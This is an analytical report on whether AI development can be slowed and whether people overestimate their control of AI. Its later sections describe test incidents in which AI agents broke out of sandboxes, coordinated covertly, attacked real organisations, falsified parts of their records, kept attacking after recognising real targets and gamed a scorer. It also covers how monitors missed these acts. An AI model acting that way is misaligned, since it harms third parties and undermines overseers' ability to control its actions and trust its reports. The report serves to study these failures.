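AGI is probably possible, since human brains can do the tasks it would need to do and nobody has found a reason why only brains could. Many AI researchers doubt that current methods will lead to AGI, but if they are right, it may just take longer. How hard it would be to stop development depends more on who could afford to build it. If training such a system takes a data centre that only ten organisations can pay for, only those ten need to be restrained, but if a student could do it on a laptop, people everywhere would have to be monitored. Computing tends to get cheaper, so a coalition that was large enough at first might have to keep adding members.

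Katja Grace, the lead author of the AI Impacts surveys, disputes the second premise. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she points out that there are many machines nobody builds because they would be useless, such as one that spreads caviar on roads. She thinks AI would also be useless if it were very likely to kill everyone, including whoever built it.

However, developers disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it takes only one who thinks a system is safe enough to build. A developer who puts the risk of disaster at 1% may see a strong reason to build a system that one who puts it at 50% would refuse to build. The second premise is therefore likely to hold as long as people can reasonably disagree about the danger.

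People don't always pursue a valuable technology, even when nobody is stopping them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. According to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. AI is unlikely to suffer the same neglect, because companies are working much harder on it than anyone worked on penicillin in the 1930s.

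People who accept the third premise tend to imagine that restraint would need a treaty that every country signs and keeps against its own interests. Grace replies that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. In other cases custom is enough. Some people think historic dress looks better than modern clothes, but they don't wear it to work. Sand is a poor comparison for AI while building AI makes people rich. Custom is a better one, since an engineer might turn down a job if her friends would despise her for taking it, but such disapproval may not influence a rival government.

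When people talk about a rival in AI development, they usually mean China. Dafoe's argument about competition seems to apply to this rivalry, because a country that held back would fall behind one that didn't. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. Followers can train their models on the leaders' outputs, copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work, and hire or spy on people who know the details.

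If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of the help they get from following them. ChinaTalk concludes that limiting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to do AI research, would therefore cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. Longer safety tests before each release might even widen the lead. These estimates are untested, and Chinese companies might find other ways to catch up. They also imply that the United States could not pause alone for ten years and stay ahead, since its lead is only six or seven months.

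Grace argues that if the United States wants to slow down and keeps going only because of China, then China could propose that both slow down and expect the Americans to agree. It is unclear whether China would want to. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China was calling the American proposals a "Cold War tactic".

### Whether, when, how and by whom

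Suppose that all three premises are true, but that laws and treaties delay AGI from 2030 to 2060. Someone who said in 2026 that AGI was inevitable would have been right. The delay would still have given engineers thirty more years to work on safety, and most of today's office workers would have retired. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk often treat any force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited, so that if nobody can delay AI forever, they count a delay as worth nothing. (She adds that this may be unfair to them.)

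Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, separates these questions. He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". The danger depends, for example, on how carefully a company trains a model and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment.

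Amodei sounds more like a believer in inevitability when he discusses whether to build AI at all. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The second and third are reasons not to want a pause. Only the first concerns feasibility, and it is an objection to stopping while others continue. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, so he evidently thinks that Anthropic, at least, can stop.

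In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Dario Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. If Amodei said yes, his disagreement with people who want a ban would be about what other countries would do, and evidence about China could change his mind. If he said no, whether a pause is feasible would hardly matter to his position.

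The historian Alex Roland offers another way to separate these questions, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies to AI. A technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. They choose once when they invent the technology and again when they decide whether to adopt it. A parliament that failed to prevent the invention of a machine that can grade essays or choose bombing targets could still forbid schools or armies to use it. Believers in inevitability would answer that an army that doesn't adopt the technology will lose to one that does, which is often a good argument for weapons but a much weaker one for essay grading.

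### When the belief makes itself true

Whether a belief in inevitability does any harm depends on what each developer would gain by racing. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are deciding whether to race to build AGI or hold back until they know how to make it safe. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for each company.

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder holds back | Alder 4, Birch 4 | Alder 0, Birch 3 |
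| Alder races | Alder 3, Birch 0 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

Both companies do best if both hold back, but Alder has to choose without knowing what Birch will do. Let *p* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* to Alder, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is worth more when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is more than two-thirds.

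If Alder thinks there is a 60% chance that Birch will hold back, holding back is worth 2.4 to Alder and racing is worth 2.6, so Alder races. Birch reasons the same way and also races. They get 2 each, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that the race was inevitable. If both had put the chance at 70%, holding back would have been worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so both would have held back and got 4 each, even though the technology and the rewards were the same.

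The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of belief a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the standard example, which Jedlička repeats, customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, and it fails because they all withdraw their money. In the same way, a respected adviser could start the race by telling Alder and Birch that nobody can stop it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say more generally that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is false.

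If a company that races alone gets 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for any probability *p*. Alder should then race even if it is certain that Birch will hold back. Both would still prefer the 4 each they get if both hold back to the 2 each they get if both race, but trusting each other would not lead them to hold back. The adviser's speech does no harm in this case because they would have raced anyway.

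A penalty could help in the second case. If a government fined each company 1.5 for racing, a lone racer would get 3.5 and two racers would get 0.5 each. Holding back would then be the better choice if the other company was more than 50% likely to hold back as well. With a fine of more than 2, holding back would be better whatever the other company did. Critics who say that talk of inevitability causes the race are therefore assuming that the real rewards are like those in the first case. If the rewards are like those in the second, the critics should worry more about the lack of a fine than about the talk.

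The example makes restraint look more likely than it is, because there are more than two developers. If Alder had five rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance of all five holding back would be only 59%.

### How dangerous the prize is

Grace describes three similar games that differ in how dangerous AI is. In each, a player who builds AI loses 1. In the arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. In the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anybody builds. The safety-or-suicide race has a 50% chance of turning out like the arms race and a 50% chance of turning out like the suicide race.

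| Game | Both hold back | Builds alone | Holds back alone | Both build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In the arms race each player should always build, and in the suicide race neither ever should. In the third game each player should do whatever the other does, as in the first version of the Alder and Birch example. Which game the players are in depends heavily on the chance of disaster, which Grace puts at 50%. With her other numbers unchanged, the game becomes an arms race if the chance is below 45%, and a suicide race if it is above 90%.

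Grace says that she made the numbers up, and in this set human extinction is only ten times as bad as the cost of building. These numbers seem to favour racing, since few people put the chance of disaster as high as 45%. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, building while the other player holds back stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster is above about 0.9%. Someone who thinks the risk is only 2% could then still want to hold back, provided the other player does too.

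In this game, one builder is enough to create the whole danger, and a second adds nothing to it. If a rival is already building, a player therefore does better by holding back only if the chance of disaster is above 90%, however bad the disaster would be. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about whether to race, if only one of them thinks the rival might hold back.

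The assumption that a second builder adds no danger is doubtful, and Grace drops it in a more detailed model where each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of each side's safety work also benefits the other. In one of her examples, unsafe AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety. The other developer's best choice is to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning, because making a reckless rival safer is worth more than beating it. Grace doubts that these models are very good, but her examples support her only claim, that it isn't obvious whether a worried developer should speed up or slow down.

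### Technologies that people held back

History might show whether the third premise is usually true. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a promising technology, often when others thought it inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". Edward Teller planned a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA even cancelled an AI programme, a ten-year effort to build "machines that think".

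Some of Maas's cases have little to do with restraint. DARPA moved its AI funding to more practical computing, which suggests that it was disappointed with AI rather than afraid of it. Maas says that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers found petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. In the oddest case, investors in England neglected the mechanised sawmill for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. A false belief about what is possible can therefore hold a technology back as well as push it forward.

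Maas later listed about 160 possible cases of technological restraint, many of which still needed analysis. Even a complete list wouldn't show how often restraint works, because it would leave out the technologies that people tried and failed to restrain. Maas points to a bias in the other direction. Rejected weapons are less well remembered than those that armies built, and historians may wrongly assume that the rejected ones would never have worked.

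Nuclear weapons are the most important case. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that states undertook or considered, and they abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. People failed to prevent the bomb from existing, but they had a great deal of influence over who got it. Anyone who thought that every country able to build one would inevitably do so was wrong.

AI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways. Both offer military power, and both depend on something hard to make, enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs and advanced chips for AI. But an AI company can sell each improved model to the public and spend the proceeds on the next, whereas nuclear weapons have no such market. Chips also have many harmless uses, and a thief can copy a stolen model but not a stolen warhead. Many countries without nuclear weapons could rely on an ally that had them, but it is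 unclear what the equivalent would be for a country without AGI.

Restraint on AGI would also have to achieve something different from restraint on nuclear weapons. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries is a success because each country can control its own. Limiting AGI to nine companies might achieve very little if it would escape their control, though nine would be much better than a thousand if the main danger is that people will misuse it.

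Human cloning is a better example of people not building something at all. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since. Grace notes that countries barely pursue cloning or genetic modification of humans, although they have no explicit agreement and she thinks genetic modification would make them more competitive. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. The second premise was true in that case, since somebody did have a strong reason to go ahead. But other scientists didn't rush to follow him, so one violation didn't end the restraint.

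However, restraint is easier when it means giving up little. A country that modified its children's genes would wait twenty years for any advantage, and most parents don't want a clone. An AI company can profit from a better model within weeks. A single violation could also matter more with AI than with gene editing, because millions of people could download a model once someone releases it.

The closest precedent for slowing AI may be research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists combine genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s the researchers themselves organised a moratorium, then agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California, on guidelines that prohibited some experiments. The moratorium was short, but it gave them time to write the rules, which lasted longer. Many of the researchers depended on public grants, so the bodies that funded them could enforce the rules.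 The leading AI companies depend on investors and customers, who have no such enforcement role.

Maas doesn't think history shows that restraint on AI will be easy. In 2022 he wrote that long projects with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion had helped past restraint, and he thought all three were absent or weaker for AI. By September 2026, almost two-thirds of Americans were telling pollsters that AI was developing too fast, so public aversion is no longer so weak, although the other two conditions still seem to be missing.

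Stopping a technology can also be a mistake. According to Grace, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban is evidence that a valuable technology can be stopped, but it also shows why someone might not want to stop one.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

At the beginning of 2026, AI companies seemed to be moving away from restraint. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that promise in February. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which makes its restraint depend on its rivals' progress.

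In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. The statement says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

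OpenAI slowed down on its own after its agents attacked another company during a test. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote the next day that the most advanced work in AI seemed to be "sort of paused", like a motor race with drivers slowing down behind a safety car. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement. Racing drivers slow down because the rules apply to all of them and officials punish anyone who overtakes.

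On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those countries then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

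Amodei's proposal was more modest than that headline. Pacing, as he defines it, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a company is doing but doesn't slow it down. He had seen little sense in the pause that scientists called for in 2023 because he thought researchers could learn little from the models of the time about how to align a dangerous one, so companies would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time.

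Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. It also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

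These decisions are good evidence against the strongest form of the inevitability belief, that competition forces every company to go as fast as it can. OpenAI gave up time and probably money while its rivals were free to carry on. The decisions are much weaker evidence that the industry can restrain itself. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal thought it unlikely that every leading laboratory would pause, and no such pause has happened since.

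The American government refused to order a slowdown in AI development. According to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, President Trump promised at the end of September never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Refusing to slow AI development implies that it could be slowed, so this position isn't a belief in inevitability.

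On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

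### What has followed since October

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way for companies to agree on a limit. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), they would measure each model's perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better), and would not go below an agreed score until they could monitor their models well enough. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about 0.91 and its latest models below 0.8.

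A shared measure would help companies judge whether their rivals were holding back. But Pachocki concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so a company could obey a limit on perplexity and keep making its models more capable. He didn't say what the first limit should be, and no company is bound by one.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier (most advanced) models until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half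 of a three-month lead.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which will make up for part of the lost time. The company announced the delay less than two weeks after it listed its shares on 19 November, which raised $81.3 billion and brought in many new shareholders. That suggests investors' demands don't always rule out a pause, at least a short one.

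Google seems to have continued developing AI. It released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a website that republishes commentary. This is weak evidence that Google rejected a slower pace, because the source is secondhand and companies finish most of the work on a model before releasing it. But nobody appears to have persuaded Google to hold those models back.

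In a statement published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI says that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". In the example of Alder and Birch, this is uncertainty about *p*. OpenAI also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. But this describes only what OpenAI would do, and someone who believes in inevitability can answer that another company would build it instead.

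Outside evaluators could reduce the uncertainty if companies gave them enough access. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full access an employee would have, partly to protect company secrets. He also objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry to raise its standards, because a company that races to set a good example still makes the others race.

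Other critics object to regulation as the remedy. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei has thought hard about how to align AI but not at all about how to align the officials who would regulate it. He also says, according to Freedom Bunker, that the biggest companies would end up writing the rules and keeping newcomers out. He is arguing that steering could go badly, which assumes that officials would have real power over AI.

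### One company's pause and everyone's restraint

The steps that companies have taken and the law that Amodei wants differ mainly in whom they bind.

| Step | Who holds back | For how long | Who decides when it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's training pause in September | OpenAI | Until it is confident in its new safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
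| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps to build the next one | Anthropic | 14 days for each model | Anthropic |
| The wait that Amodei wants Congress to require | Every frontier company under American law | 60 to 90 days for each much more capable model | The law, with an agency able to extend it |

A company that pauses can resume whenever it likes. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A rival deciding whether to hold back therefore can't count on Anthropic to continue a pause. A company can still pause without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training in November after giving up its promise in February.

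Lasting restraint would need rules that cover every company able to build the most advanced systems, a way to check compliance, and penalties large enough to deter racing. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that refused could endanger the public. He would let a qualified agency block the training or use of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though he proposes no specific levels. No such law existed in early December 2026, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it does not slow development in either country.

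Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on its successors, except for safety research, and wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition affects Anthropic. The 14-day wait is an experiment, which may explain part of the difference, but a company would also be expected to act this way if it thought a long wait was worthwhile and couldn't wait that long unless its rivals did. If so, about seven to eleven more weeks of waiting with each new model depend on whether anyone can make those rivals wait too.

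## Whether people overestimate their control of AI systems

A law that makes companies wait before building an AI system doesn't help them control the system once it exists. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had believed the models could not reach the internet.

### Feeling in control

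In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer defined the illusion of control as expecting personal success to be more likely than the objective odds warrant. In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar each. Some chose their ticket, and others took whichever one the seller handed them. When someone later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although choosing a ticket doesn't change its chance of winning.

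Langer thought that people mistake chance for skill when a situation involves things that usually go with skill, such as choice and practice. An engineer who designs a test for an AI system and runs it thousands of times without trouble has had a lot of both. But she also has real influence over what happens. The lottery players had none, so the experiment couldn't have shown people underestimating their influence. It shows how an engineer might come to overestimate her control, but it doesn't show that she does.

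Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A person may follow a machine's bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors would follow bad advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in judging a chatbot's answers critically, to diagnose six written cases, for which they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other half.

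The gap may exaggerate the bias, because doctors in the second group had good advice on all six cases. Some of the difference could come from the first group missing that help, rather than being misled by bad advice. A third group without a chatbot would have separated the two effects. Still, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a chatbot's mistakes probably has a weaker safeguard than it thinks, even if it trains the doctors.

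### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, programs that take long series of steps on their own. It switched off the safeguards that block such work in its public products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. That left the sandbox, a closed computing environment around each agent, as the main protection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The agents were not supposed to be able to reach the internet or one another.

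Both beliefs were false. The sandboxes got software from a shared service that was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, got online and left messages for each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open AI models and datasets.

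The agents were mostly trying to pass a test that some of them couldn't pass honestly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. The scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

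OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
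| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the attack |

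Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The response of 27 June was almost the reverse of automation bias, because people dismissed an automated alert as unimportant. They may have had reasons. If 99 alerts in 100 are harmless, someone who dismisses every alert is right 99 times and gets very little practice at recognising a serious one. OpenAI has since changed the default for its most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

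The sandbox had also been designed for less capable systems. OpenAI wrote in its report that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. People who underestimate a system's abilities often overestimate their control of it because they guard against the wrong things.

In Field's survey, about a third of experts agreed that we can always turn AIs off if they misbehave. OpenAI's experience suggests that being able to turn them off doesn't help until someone knows they are misbehaving. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop its agents. It ended the test, shut down the family of models that had driven the attack on Hugging Face, locked away their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and rebuilt the affected computers. But the attack had died down by 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew about it. METR found that many of the agents' runs had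 ended early on 12 July, but could not say why.

OpenAI says its newer monitoring, which reads the reasoning models write down as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for customers. These results suggest that OpenAI already had much of what it needed but had not applied it to the tests. However, the company made both estimates after studying the incident, and monitoring that would have caught this break-in may miss a different kind of failure.

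METR's investigation, the main outside check on OpenAI's account, was limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost everything it reviewed dates from 7 July or later. What is known about the missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's published report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

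The investigators had their own problem with trusting machines. They had over a thousand very long records to read, so they handed much of the work to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents". And in about 7% of the records they evaluated, OpenAI's agents had successfully falsified small parts of what they had done. (OpenAI says that the tampering it observed did not affect the records that its own monitors see.)

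### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for the fictional targets of its exercises. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a test environment from Irregular, an outside partner, had a live connection that neither company knew about, so Claude didn't have to break out of it to reach the internet.

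Anthropic discovered the incidents because of a disclosure by OpenAI. Two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The first two victims it was able to contact had noticed nothing. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

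Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read a random thousand of them would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic had been checking its tests in much this way, generally reviewing a sample of records afterwards, and that it was "largely relying on a single layer of defense". A safeguard that fails this rarely will seem perfect to the people who use it, so when a company runs the same kind of test hundreds of thousands of times, a long period without trouble is weak evidence that the safeguard is reliable.

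The July review was also falsely reassuring. It used AI agents to search the records and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found those tests and discovered that a fourth incident had occurred during them in January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about why the models had attacked. In July it said that Claude had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise, and that the incidents were therefore closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based this on Claude's written reasoning. To check, researchers edited the evidence the models saw and reran them from points in the original records. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, mostly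 carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In July, Anthropic had also expressed cautious optimism because the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In the reruns, that model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run by chance.

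Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this sort of behaviour. But a newer kind, an AI system that checks a model's written reasoning afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real, the same mistake Anthropic had made in July.

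The company now asks its partners to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to make sure the tasks can be solved, and to monitor the model while it works. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open and made the statement false.

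### How much the incidents prove

Both companies trusted safeguards that didn't work, but other safeguards might have worked. Anthropic's case is especially weak evidence that AI can't be controlled, because no barrier was in the AI's way, so the case doesn't show whether one would have held. OpenAI's case is more troubling because its agents did get past a barrier. Even so, OpenAI had left its monitors off during the tests and let the tests continue after an alert.

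Some critics think the word "rogue" hides all this. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Homeland Security Newswire's *The 'War Games' Problem*, by a scholar of technology law, says such headlines make it seem that companies could do little to control their agents. Campolo and Crawford raised the same worry about excuses when discussing older systems. *The 'War Games' Problem* adds that nobody should be surprised when software pursues every available option if its makers haven't told it the limits. That explanation fits Anthropic, whose instructions never said which systems were off limits. It fits OpenAI less well, because some of its agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task and then did it, while others refused to take part.

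Stuart Russell went further. At a conference in November, he said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and that OpenAI had lost a big part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agents did gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The same article reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In July, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents, but stopped them within about a day of the alert on the 19th. By the panel's definition, Russell is right that control was lost for a time, but the belief that AI is uncontrollable is about whether people could have kept it.

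News reports are also a poor guide to how often control fails. They leave out failures that were never detected or disclosed, and Anthropic's first case went unnoticed for about seven months. But they leave out successes too, because companies don't announce that a sandbox held. Anthropic's search of 481 million records gives some idea of both, but it covers only one company and relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged.

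Disclosure also depends on the choices of investigators and companies. METR's investigators were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. In September, OpenAI announced a new system for reporting incidents, along with six more cases, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. If reported incidents rise after that, it may be because companies are looking harder.

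### Ordinary controls

The best-known argument that people can keep control of AI comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but stayed under human control. They describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and say that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

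*AI as Normal Technology*, in the version published in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, imagines a world in which AI is far more advanced and a growing share of people's work is controlling it. It predicts that the largest effects will take decades because organisations adopt technologies slowly, and that this delay would give people time to learn from mistakes. It also rejects technological determinism and warns that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

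Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the events of 2026 in an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took too few precautions, and say that existing security methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think these methods are enough, and they call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem. They want research into better methods, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes in how companies are run so that people use them. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

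Their view is now more demanding than it was in 2025. They say people will be able to control more capable agents only if enough is invested in control, and they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace. The condition makes their view more plausible but harder to refute, since a supporter could blame any future failure on too little investment. To make the view testable, they would have to say in advance how much investment is enough.

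### Systems that outgrow their controls

People who expect AI to escape control usually base that expectation on how companies make it. Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that training a model is often more like steering an organism's growth than building something by a well-understood process. Developers reward a model for completing tasks, and sometimes the easiest way to complete a task is to get around a restriction. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack had rewarded such cheating, which became more common during the run.

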